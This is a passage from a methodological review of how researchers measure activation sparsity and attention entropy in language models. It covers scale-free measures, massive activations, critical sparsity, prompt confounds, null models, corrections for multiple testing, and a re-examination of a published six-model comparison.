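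The average absolute entry also depends on the vector's scale. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) use it as one of several measures in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, a study of whether harder tasks make hidden states sparser, and treat lower values as sparser. They acknowledge the dependence on scale and compare values only within one model, layer and token position, where they expect the vectors to have similar lengths. Reporting the RMS for each condition would show whether the lengths are similar. Another remedy is to count small entries using a threshold set at a fraction of each vector's own RMS. In a Gaussian vector, 8% of the entries have absolute values below a tenth of the RMS at any scale (own arithmetic).

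### Scale-free measures need a baseline

Four common measures give the same value for a vector h and for any rescaled copy of it. In these definitions, d is the number of entries:

- **Top-k energy** is the sum of h_j² over the largest k percent of entries, by absolute value, divided by the sum of h_j² over all entries.
- **Hoyer sparsity** is (√d − Σ|h_j| / √(Σ h_j²)) / (√d − 1). It is 0 when all entries have the same absolute value and 1 when only one is nonzero.
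- **The Gini index**, which economists use for inequality of wealth, is the average difference in absolute value between two entries, divided by twice the average absolute value.
- **Effective rank**, as Jin and colleagues define it, is exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j) / d, where p_j is the share of h_j² in the total. It runs in the opposite direction, from 1 for equal entries down to 1/d for a single nonzero one.

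None of these measures gives zero sparsity for random noise. In a Gaussian vector, the largest 5% of entries by magnitude are those more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. Their share of the energy (the sum of squared entries) is 0.05 + 2 × 1.96 × φ(1.96) = 0.28, where φ is the standard normal density. The same calculation for the largest 10% gives 0.44. The table applies all the measures to four artificial vectors with 4,096 entries each (own arithmetic).

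| Vector | Share below 0.01 | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy | Hoyer | Gini | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.8% | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.02 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian (1), then ReLU | 50% | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian (1), one entry set to 100 | 0.8% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.004 |

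In a vector of Gaussian noise, the largest 5% of the entries hold 28% of the energy. After ReLU this baseline rises to 44%, because half of the entries are zero. Jin and colleagues report average Top-5% energies between 57% and 76% for the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, under four kinds of prompt. These values are at least twice the 28% baseline, so the vectors are more concentrated than noise, though a few very large entries would be enough to produce them.

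The measures can also disagree about which of two vectors is sparser. Only the Gini index met all six of Hurley and Rickard's criteria. Hoyer sparsity failed one because it changes when a vector is joined to a copy of itself, but the change is negligible for vectors with thousands of entries. Their comparison did not include Top-k energy, which fails the criterion that making entries more equal should reduce sparsity. In the vector (10, 3, 1), the largest entry holds 91% of the energy. Moving one unit from the second entry to the third makes the entries more equal, giving (10, 2, 2), but raises the largest entry's share to 93% (own arithmetic).

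### Two meanings of effective rank

Jin and colleagues compute effective rank from a single vector, while Szatkowski and colleagues use a matrix whose rows are the activation vectors of all the tokens in a batch. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular patterns, each with a strength σ_k. Dividing each strength by their total gives shares p_k, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k). Szatkowski and colleagues then divide this by the width of the vectors.

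These two calculations can give opposite results because the single-vector version depends on how many entries each token uses, while the matrix version depends on how many different patterns the tokens use between them. If each of d tokens activates a single, different neuron, the single-vector version is 1/d, its lowest possible value, and the matrix version is 1, its highest. If every token has the same vector with equal entries, the single-vector version is 1 and the matrix version is 1/d (own arithmetic).

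Checking a formula against the published values can also reveal a mismatch. For one set of prompts, Jin and colleagues report an average Top-5% energy of 0.57 and an average effective rank of 0.67. By their formula, a single vector with a Top-5% energy of 0.57 can have an effective rank of at most 0.35. Even if the vectors vary widely, an average energy of 0.57 limits the average effective rank to 0.50 (own arithmetic). The published ranks must therefore come from a different calculation, perhaps the entropy divided by ln d, which can produce values of this size.

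### Massive activations

In the last row of the table, a single entry with value 100 among 4,095 ordinary ones holds 71% of the vector's energy (own arithmetic). It nearly triples the Top-5% energy and reduces the effective rank by a factor of more than 100, but it barely changes the Gini index, which does not square the entries.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that hidden states contain a handful of activations as much as 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. An average over all tokens will therefore include them, but a measurement at one later token may not.

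Massive activations seem to carry little information about the particular text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts evidence that setting them to zero severely damages a model, but replacing them with their average over many inputs does no significant harm. They work much like constants that the model needs. They also draw attention to their tokens, which connects them loosely to the attention sinks of the previous section. Rizwan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a gate on each head's output reduced the largest activation, averaged over layers, from about 1,053 to about 94, and attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token.

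The main danger in comparing prompts is that a small cause can have a large effect on the measure. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single fixed channel in the input to one feed-forward layer controls whether a token develops massive activations. If that channel crosses its threshold at the measured token in only one of the two conditions, every energy-based measure will show a large difference. Finding this difference in several layers would not confirm it independently. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once a massive activation has appeared, its token's hidden state keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers that follow.

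Comparisons between models are even more easily distorted, because the largest activations differ widely in size. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), they reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance across those layers' hidden states, while models like Llama-3-8B need hundreds.

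Because the coordinates are fixed in a given model, a researcher can identify them once and then compute each measure with and without them. If a difference between conditions disappears when they are excluded, it came from a few near-constant entries and not from the rest of the representation.

### Basis and width

Sparsity also depends on the coordinate system. The vector (1, 0) has a Hoyer sparsity of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length and a Hoyer sparsity of 0 (own arithmetic). The model's own coordinates are a good choice for MLP activations because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. The case for using them is weaker for hidden states, because a rotated hidden state contains the same information. A model could compute the same function with it if the learned constants of its normalization layers were absorbed into its matrices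 and the matrices were rotated to match.

In practice, trained models favour particular coordinates, but this depends partly on how they were trained. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, who replaced the usual Adam optimizer with one chosen to avoid favouring any coordinates. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model did not develop the usual outliers. The hidden states of two models could therefore differ in sparsity because of their optimizers. The matrix version of effective rank does not change under rotation, so it is safer to use on hidden states, although massive activations still affect it.

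Width also complicates comparisons. The top 5% of a vector is 38 entries if the vector has 768 and 205 if it has 4,096 (own arithmetic), and two massive coordinates make up a larger share of the narrower vector. Studies that compare models of different widths should report both the number and the share of active entries, since the two can move in opposite directions, as they did when Li and colleagues widened T5.

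### Critical sparsity

Szatkowski and colleagues define critical sparsity as the largest share of activations that they can set to zero while the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. This measure doesn't require deciding beforehand which entries are small enough to ignore.

They use a top-p rule, which keeps the smallest set of entries in each vector whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total and sets the rest to zero. In the vector (5, 3, 1, 1), with p at 0.8, the rule keeps the 5 and the 3, so the sparsity is 50% (own arithmetic). They apply the same p in every layer and measure sparsity and accuracy for a range of p values. The method needs no extra training, and rescaling a vector does not change which entries the rule keeps.

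The main experiments cover thirteen pretrained models from the Gemma3, LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. The nine tasks include science questions, common-sense reasoning, trivia and predicting the last word of a passage. The table gives the average critical sparsity of the intermediate vector. The last column shows how many neurons per layer remain in the pretrained model (our calculation, rounded).

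| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Neurons kept per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50.2% | 50.0% | 3,400 |
| Gemma3-4B | 58.6% | 62.8% | 4,200 |
| Gemma3-12B | 69.5% | 78.8% | 4,700 |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.1% | 84.1% | 5,600 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 44.4% | 45.0% | 4,600 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 49.6% | 58.1% | 4,100 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 51.9% | 62.0% | 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.5% | 43.9% | 2,600 |
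| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.5% | 52.9% | 4,400 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.2% | 59.8% | 3,200 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 60.0% | 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.7% | 69.4% | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 68.8% | 9,500 |

Larger models generally tolerate a larger share of zeros. The rise is steady in Gemma3 and LLaMA3 but irregular in Qwen2.5, and Szatkowski and colleagues suggest this is because the Qwen models do not grow evenly in depth and width. The largest Gemma3 model still needs about 2,200 more neurons per layer than the smallest, even though it can lose 74% of its intermediate activations and the smallest only 50%. Instruction tuning has no uniform effect. Szatkowski and colleagues describe the differences between pretrained and instruction-tuned models as consistent across architectures, but their sparsity values for the intermediate vector fall after tuning in four of the six Qwen models.

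Critical sparsity also varied from task to task. It tended to be higher on tasks where a model was more accurate, but Szatkowski and colleagues found no clear trend. In LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens, critical sparsity in the more tolerant of two settings ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, to 83% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. They conclude that a threshold tuned on one dataset may not suit another. But in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, sparsity averaged over these blocks was very similar across tasks.

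Part of the variation between tasks may come from the 99% criterion. It allows a drop of 0.9 percentage points on a task with 90% accuracy but only 0.4 points on one with 40%, which favours easy tasks. Sampling error matters too. If zeroing activations turns 2.5% of the answers on a 1,000-question test from wrong to right and another 2.5% from right to wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 0.7 points, as large as the drop allowed at 70% accuracy (own arithmetic). Accuracy can also fall for incidental reasons. When Szatkowski and colleagues tested a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B on general knowledge, higher sparsity tended to make its answers longer, so they ran past the length limit.

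The rule for selecting entries seems to matter less. Keeping a fixed number of the largest entries gave very similar curves, as did variants of top-p that weight large entries more or less heavily. A threshold set relative to the largest entry did worse in some cases. Massive activations are still a problem. Some layers of Gemma3-27B had unusually high sparsity in their gates, which Szatkowski and colleagues attribute to a few huge values that dominate the sum.

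Unlike a count of small entries, critical sparsity measures an effect on the model's behaviour. A small activation can matter if it is multiplied by large weights, which a count would miss. Critical sparsity also applies to any nonlinearity. The matrix version of effective rank was a poor substitute because gates and intermediate vectors had similar effective ranks, even though the intermediate vectors tolerated far more zeros.

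However, a model may use many neurons in normal operation and still answer correctly when their activations are set to zero, because other neurons carry the same information. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their values as lower bounds, since a method tailored to each layer might remove more activations. Critical sparsity is also calculated from accuracy over a whole set of questions, so it cannot be used to compare how many neurons a model used on individual prompts. A high value also does not identify what the remaining neurons compute.

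## Choosing prompts, controls and null models

Attention entropy may be lower on arithmetic problems than on film reviews. But the arithmetic prompts probably also are shorter, contain more digits and follow a stricter template, and each of these differences could lower the entropy. Changing the formula cannot separate these explanations, but well-chosen prompts can separate some of them. For the rest, a researcher needs a null model, which shows how large a difference arises in a system known to lack the mechanism in question.

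### Confounds in the prompts

| Confound | Why it can change the statistics | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More visible tokens raise the maximum entropy | Equal numbers of tokens in every condition, at several lengths |
| Token frequency | Models get far more training on common tokens than on rare ones | The same tokens in every condition, or failing that, log frequency as a covariate |
| Digits and symbols | Tokenizers split numbers in their own ways, and delimiters can act as sinks | The same items in every condition |
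| Template | Different ways of presenting a task engage different heads | One template for all tasks, or every template combined with every task |
| Position | The first token often acts as a sink, and later tokens see more text | Measurement at the same positions, with the items in random order |
| Familiarity | A model may have memorised well-known texts | Newly generated items with similar average surprisal |

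The effect of token frequency is easy to underestimate. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared the attention that words receive in BERT and other transformers with how long twelve people looked at them. One baseline used only each word's frequency in the British National Corpus. When people judged the sentiment of film reviews, this baseline correlated with their viewing times better than any of the transformers did. When they looked for relations between entities in Wikipedia sentences, BERT's attention correlated best. Without the frequency baseline, readers could easily have mistaken the correlations on film reviews for a deeper similarity between transformers and people.

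Token frequency also affects training. Frequencies follow a power law, so the parameters tied to individual tokens receive updates at rates that differ by orders of magnitude (*Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*, 2026). A rare token's vector may therefore be unusual simply because the model has had little training on it.

The prompt template can change which attention heads represent a task, even when the task stays the same. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) identified the 20 heads most involved in representing a task when an instruction described it, and the 20 most involved when worked examples demonstrated it. The two sets were mostly different. A study that explained its easy task in words and demonstrated its hard task with examples could therefore find large differences in which heads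 were involved, caused by the prompt format rather than by difficulty.

Holding one property of a prompt constant can change another. In their letter-counting task, Xue and colleagues varied one factor at a time around a baseline of 40 letters. They kept the winning letter's margin at 10% of the sequence, so the absolute margin grew from 2 letters in a sequence of 20 to 6 in a sequence of 60. This made their result more convincing here, because direct answers got worse on longer sequences despite the larger margin. Because of rounding, the condition with distractors also had 39 letters and a margin of 3, compared with 40 and 4 in the baseline. Xue and colleagues publish the actual values, so readers can check for such unintended differences.

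### A matched design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model processes a list of numbers differently depending on what it has to do with them. Each prompt contains a list of single digits, such as "7 3 9 4 1 8", after one of three instructions: "Copy the numbers in this list:", "Count the numbers in this list:" or "Sum the numbers in this list:". The study then runs as follows:

1. Check with the model's own tokenizer that the three instructions have the same number of tokens.
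2. Write at least four wordings of each instruction, all with the same number of tokens.
3. Generate random lists of several lengths, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 digits, and put every list after every instruction.
4. Record attention entropy and activation sparsity only at the tokens of the list.
5. Let the model answer, and score the answers.
6. For each list, subtract the value under "copy" from the values under "count" and "sum".

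The fourth step matters most because the list's tokens are identical under all three instructions, occupy the same positions and have the same number of visible tokens before them. An average over the whole prompt would also include the instruction, which differs between tasks. An average over the answer would be even less comparable, since copying 40 digits takes many more tokens than giving their sum. The lists must vary in length because all lists of one length have the same count, which a model could learn to predict without using the digits.

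In a decoder, the instruction has to come before the list to affect the statistics at the list's tokens. Researchers can use this to test their code. If they move the instruction after the list, the statistics at the list's tokens must be the same for all three tasks, apart from rounding errors. Any larger difference means the code is misaligned or contains a bug.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) used a design of this kind in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. Each prompt states whether there are direct connections from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. Depending on the instruction, the model must answer either whether the path from A through B to C exists or whether A connects directly to C. The facts and the answer format stay the same. In all five models they tested, changing only the instruction altered how strongly selected heads affected later parts of the network.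 For one analysis, they calculated the average difference between a model's activations under two instructions, using graphs that require the same answer under both so that the difference would not reflect the answer.

### Interpreting a remaining difference

If entropy at the list's tokens still differs between summing and copying, at every length and across wordings, then the instruction has changed how the model processes the same digits. This is enough for a difference claim, but it doesn't show that summing is harder for the model. The tasks differ in kind, and the researcher can only assume which is harder until they have scored the answers. Showing that the difference helps to produce the sum requires an intervention.

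The instruction's wording could also change entropy, even in a model that can't add, because tokens in the list can attend to the instruction, and "sum" and "copy" have different keys and values. Using several wordings reduces this problem, but every wording of the sum instruction still refers to addition. A stricter control uses the same words in both instructions, such as "Sum, do not copy, these numbers" and "Copy, do not sum, these numbers". The researcher then has to check that the model follows the negation.

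Finding no difference is also ambiguous. The model may process the list in the same way under each instruction and do the arithmetic later, at the last token before the answer. If all prompts end in the same words, a researcher can compare that token as well. Or the model may not distinguish between the tasks, which is why the design above includes scoring the answers. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) compared attention on 100 queries that required one skill and 100 that required two, all with the same preceding context. For one combination of skills, attention was similar on both kinds of query, which suggests that the model did not distinguish between them. For another combination, which the model solved with high accuracy, attention differed.

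### Null models

A null model goes through exactly the same analysis as the trained model. Each type removes something different, so each excludes a different explanation.

| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation excluded if the effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture and prompts | The architecture or the tokens alone produce the effect |
| Shuffled weights (each matrix's trained values in random order) | Architecture, prompts and the size of the weights | The size of the trained weights produces the effect, whatever their arrangement |
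| Early checkpoint, from before the model could do the task | Whatever training produces early on | General effects of training produce it, without the skill |
| Scrambled text | The trained model and the same tokens | The choice of tokens produces it, whatever their order |
| Permuted task labels | Every measurement | The difference between the tasks is due to chance |

A comparison between a trained model and a randomly initialized null model should use the difference between conditions, not the overall level of each statistic. Before training, about half of all ReLU neurons are active and attention is usually close to even, so almost any trained model will look sparser and more focused than the null model. A more useful result would be that attention entropy differs between summing and copying in the trained model but not in the null model.

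How the researcher randomizes the weights also matters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few "features". They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. A language model then described each feature in words, and they scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. They used AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence scored near chance.

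Some of the randomized versions used Pythia's weights from before training. Others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, and their results were closer to those of the trained model. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the size of the weights can change greatly during training. An untrained network may therefore be too easy a null model, since an effect could disappear just because the weights are smaller. Shuffling the trained weights preserves any extreme values as well as the mean and variance.

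Null models can also help researchers choose between measures. Heap and colleagues recorded how many different tokens activated each feature. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained model, but not in the randomized models. This measure distinguished the trained model from the randomized ones, which the description scores had failed to do.

Early checkpoints are particularly informative about sparsity. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained models with a penalty on active neurons and found that sparsity settled after about 1,000 steps, or a billion tokens. If a model reaches its final sparsity before it can add, the level of sparsity can't be a sign that it has learned addition. Each layer needs its own comparison across checkpoints. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU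 Transformers*, found that the first and last layers of small transformers have in many ways opposite relationships to sparsity.

In the matched design, a scrambled-text control would have to scramble the instruction, because the digits are already in random order. If the effect then disappears, word order mattered, but this could be because scrambling made the text ungrammatical or unfamiliar.

Permuting the task labels only rules out chance as the explanation for a difference between tasks. If the summing prompts were all longer than the copying prompts, a difference caused by length alone would still be larger with the true labels than with nearly all the permuted ones.

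### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that appeared to respond, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats this demonstration with a BERT with random weights. The paper averages the token vectors in each of 300 film-review sentences, extracts the main directions in which these averages vary at each layer, and tests whether each direction correlates with the sentence's sentiment. Several correlations are significant at the 5% level. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple tests and states that these weak correlations would probably not survive one.

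A simple classifier trained on the random network's vectors could also predict sentiment to some extent, and a correction would not remove this result. A random network still gives different vectors to "terrible" and "wonderful", and a classifier can learn which vector goes with which sentiment. Chance accuracy is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what the model has learned.

The paper's solution is to run the full analysis on the trained model and on B randomized copies, and to calculate

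p = (1 + number of null results at least as large) / (B + 1)

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of randomized copies, B. It also sets a minimum for p, which is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

With 100 randomized copies, the paper tested three findings:

- **Sentiment in BERT:** classifiers on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers on the random networks.
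- **Parts of speech in BERT:** only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Locations in Pythia-160M:** the null models kept the trained embeddings (the vectors with which tokens enter the model) and randomized only the layers after them. The embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly above the null.

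For the matched design, the test statistic would be the average difference in entropy between summing and copying.

The paper calls this kind of test "a low bar". A small p-value shows that random weights rarely produce such a large result, but it doesn't identify the right explanation among those that remain. In the paper's example, two components each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. An explanation that includes only one of the components predicts the output perfectly, whichever one it is, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between the two explanations. Setting the first component to 1 by hand rules out the explanation that includes only the second, and setting the second to 1 rules out the one that includes only the first. Both interventions are needed to show that both components matter.

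A large p-value doesn't show that the information is absent. The early layers of BERT, for example, contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after random layers process them. The randomized copies show only how much random networks vary, so they provide no evidence about whether a second trained BERT would give the same result.

### Why sparsity emerges

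Li and colleagues randomized the training data, rather than the weights, in three experiments to test whether sparse activations come from meaningful labels, from structure in the data, or from spare capacity that lets a model memorize its training set. All three used a vision transformer that classifies images, so they provide only indirect evidence about language models.

In the first experiment, random labels replaced 50%, 70% or 100% of the true ones. Activations became sparser as the share of random labels rose to 70%. At 100%, the early layers became sparser still and the later ones denser, but no layer had more than 10% of its neurons active. The second experiment replaced the images with random pixels, and again every layer stayed below 10%. The third combined random pixels with random labels and never repeated an example, so the model had nothing to memorise. Its middle layers were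 denser, with about 10% to 20% of neurons active, still far below the 50% of an untrained network. Labels, data and memorisation all affected the level of sparsity, but none was necessary for it.

Li and colleagues therefore suspected the training process itself, and proved a limited result in support. Let a_j be the activation of neuron j in the last hidden layer and v_j its vector of output weights, so that the network's output is Σ_j a_j v_j. If the loss is half the squared distance to a target y, then its derivative with respect to the input of an active neuron i is

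v_i · (Σ_j a_j v_j − y)

Before training, the output weights are random with mean zero, uncorrelated with each other and independent of the target. Every term except j = i therefore averages to zero, which leaves a_i times the average squared length of v_i. This is positive, and gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the first step tends to reduce the activation. An untrained neuron mostly adds noise to the output, so reducing its activation reduces the error. The proof covers only the last hidden layer, and only the first step, because the weights depend on the targets after that.

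*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for intermediate layers, again for the start of training. Training updates push weights towards negative values, which lowers the inputs to the next ReLU, so more neurons output zero. This happened even in a small network trained to predict random numbers from other random numbers. In a small GPT with ReLU, sparsity reached nearly 90%. The drift was disrupted in an image model whose normalization layers subtract the mean, so the level of sparsity depends partly on design choices that have nothing to do with the task.

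*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and an earlier paper, *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), propose explanations for sparsity in deep networks throughout training. Training tends to find flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. For ReLU networks, Peng and colleagues derive an equation in which the share of active neurons equals a measure of sharpness (the opposite of flatness) divided by the product of the squared length of the block's input and the squared gradient at its activations. In their measurements, this ratio fell during training.

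The equation always holds, so the fall in the ratio still needs explaining. Peng and colleagues measured this fall but did not prove that it must happen. They do have experimental support, because network changes designed to lower the ratio improved sparsity by at least 36% relative to standard transformers, on both images and text.

These explanations are compatible, since weight drift is strongest in the first training steps and flatness matters later. Both imply that the overall level of sparsity is weak evidence of what a model has learned. Neither alone explains why one prompt activates fewer neurons than another in the same trained model, because both prompts pass through the same weights.

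### Counting independent observations

A single prompt can provide hundreds of tokens, but they share a topic, a wording and much of their context, so their statistics tend to be similar. If n tokens come from prompts of m tokens each, and two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then the number of independent observations they are worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 tokens from two 500-token prompts and a correlation of 0.2 between tokens in the same prompt, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.2), or about 10. A test that treats the tokens as independent would report a standard error ten times too small. Longer prompts barely help, because at this correlation each prompt counts as at most five independent observations. If the 1,000 tokens came from 100 prompts, they would count as about 357 (own arithmetic). If each condition has only one prompt, even 10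 is too high, because the effect of the condition can't be separated from other differences between the two prompts.

The unit of analysis is therefore the prompt. Heads are not additional observations either, since measuring 144 heads on one prompt gives 144 measurements of the same prompt. The simplest valid analysis averages over the tokens to get one value per prompt, then tests the differences between prompts that share a list.

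A mixed-effects model can handle several sources of variation at once. It is a regression that combines fixed effects, which the researcher wants to estimate, with random effects, which describe how much a sample of lists or wordings happens to vary. For the matched design, the model would be

entropy = task + length + list + wording + error

Task and length are fixed effects, and list and wording are random effects. The statistical model should also let the effect of task vary from list to list, because otherwise the standard error of the task effect will usually be too small.

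The precision of this design depends more on the number of wordings than on the number of lists. Every list appears under every task, so differences between lists cancel out, but each wording belongs to only one task. Suppose normalized entropy has a standard deviation of 0.02 between wordings of the same task and 0.05 between prompts with the same wording. With one wording and 200 prompts per task, the standard error of the difference between two tasks is 0.029. Using 10,000 prompts per task reduces it only to 0.028, while using eight wordings with 25 prompts each reduces it to 0.011 (own arithmetic).

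A permutation test has the same limit, because it has to move whole wordings between tasks. With three wordings for each of two tasks, there are 20 ways to assign them, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.10. With four wordings per task, there are 70 ways, and the minimum is 0.029 (own arithmetic).

Mohapatra and Bassett applied the same principle to their confidence intervals. They resampled 10,000 times, drawing whole groups of prompts that used the same names for the points in the graph rather than individual prompts. When they compared four models, they widened the intervals to account for the four comparisons.

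### Testing many heads

In a model with 1,024 heads, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would find about 51 significant differences even if no real differences existed. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It suits a search for candidate heads to test again, while Bonferroni suits a claim about one particular head. The number of tests includes every layer, statistic and token position the researcher tried, even those left out of the paper.

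Correcting for multiple comparisons also affects how many null models are necessary. With 100 randomized copies, the dead salmon test can't give a p-value below 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires 0.0042. That takes at least 239 copies, and correcting for 144 heads would take 2,879 (own arithmetic). Dividing each head's difference by its standard error and recording only the largest value in each null run requires fewer runs. Comparing every head of the trained model with these maximums corrects for all heads at once, so 100 runs are enough.

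Choosing the heads with the largest differences and then reporting those differences on the same prompts exaggerates the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing that the same mistake in brain research produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. With 50 lists and 1,024 independent heads that don't respond to the task, the largest average difference is typically about half a standard deviation (own arithmetic). Measuring the selected heads on new prompts, as Xue and colleagues did, removes this bias. The new prompts should have new wordings as well as new lists, because otherwise a head that responds to a particular phrase will show the difference again.

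Large samples create the opposite problem, because even tiny differences become statistically significant. Suppose that normalized entropy is on average 0.002 higher for summing than for copying, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across 10,000 lists. The mean difference is four standard errors from zero, yet summing has the higher entropy for only about 52% of the lists (own arithmetic, assuming a normal distribution and ignoring variation between wordings). Researchers should report the difference in its original units with a confidence interval, along with its size relative to the variation between prompts. For comparison, they should also report the same difference in the null model and the change in entropy from doubling the list length.

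## Checking a published comparison of six models

*Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compares six models on twelve kinds of task. It includes the formulas, threshold and prompts used, so a reader can check much of the study by hand.

One of the models, BERT-Base, is an encoder. The other five are decoders: GPT-2, Qwen-1.5-0.5B, BLOOM-560M, Phi-1 and StableLM-3B. They range from 110 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Each task category has two prompts, such as "What is the capital of France?" for factual questions. Every model received the same 24 prompts, which makes 144 measurements. (The abstract calls these 144 task-model combinations, but there are 72, with two prompts each.)

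The study makes three main claims:

- Mathematical reasoning produces the highest attention entropy in every model. Its average is 195.66, against 47.03 for scientific explanations, the lowest category.
- Decoders are sparser than the encoder, with an average sparsity of 0.276 against 0.039.
- These profiles can help people choose a model for a task and allocate computing resources.

### Mathematics and prompt length

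The paper's formula for attention entropy is

H_att = −(1/LH) Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i Σ_j A_ij log A_ij

where L is the number of layers, H is the number of heads per layer, and A_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j. The formula averages over layers and heads, but it adds up the entropies of all the query tokens i without dividing by their number. A longer prompt therefore scores higher even if each token spreads its attention in the same way.

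The table compares the reported entropies with the lengths of the printed prompts. We counted the tokens ourselves, treating each word, run of digits and punctuation mark as one. Real tokenizers differ slightly and split some rare words into several tokens.

| Category | Tokens in the two prompts | Reported entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 15, 8 | 195.66 |
| Logical puzzles | 5, 9 | 108.27 |
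| Technical code | 8, 7 | 94.11 |
| Creative writing | 8, 5 | 83.09 |
| Language tasks | 7, 6 | 80.94 |
| Emotional content | 8, 8 | 80.79 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 6, 6 | 75.78 |
| Conversational chat | 7, 7 | 72.25 |
| Philosophical queries | 7, 6 | 68.43 |
| Factual questions | 7, 5 | 62.46 |
| Instruction following | 5, 5 | 57.02 |
| Scientific explanations | 3, 5 | 47.03 |

Mathematics has the longest prompts and scientific explanations have the shortest. Across all twelve categories, the rank correlation between average prompt length and entropy is 0.80, and it is still 0.73 without mathematics (own arithmetic). Emotional content fits the pattern badly because it ranks second in length but only sixth in entropy. Logical puzzles have higher entropy than expected from their length, but the paper seems to print them in shortened form. For example, "If all roses are flowers" is only the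 beginning of a puzzle.

Prompt length could also account for the size of the gap. As given earlier, the maximum entropy for a text of T tokens is ln T! in a decoder and T ln T in an encoder. The average maximum for the two mathematics prompts is therefore 5.9 times that for the two science prompts in a decoder, and 3.3 times in BERT, which adds a marker at each end of the text. The reported entropies differ by a factor of 4.2 (own arithmetic). If each model's entropy were the same fraction of its maximum in both categories, a gap of about this size would appear without any difference in how the models process mathematics.

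Length alone could therefore explain the result. But attention may also be more even on mathematics, and the published averages can't separate the two effects.

BERT's results suggest that a model can have high mathematics entropy without doing the mathematics. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *BERT*, the model was trained to predict masked tokens and whether one sentence follows another. That training doesn't teach it to solve an equation in a prompt, yet its mathematics entropy is 217.35, close to Phi-1's 231.94, the highest in the study.

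### Values above the maximum

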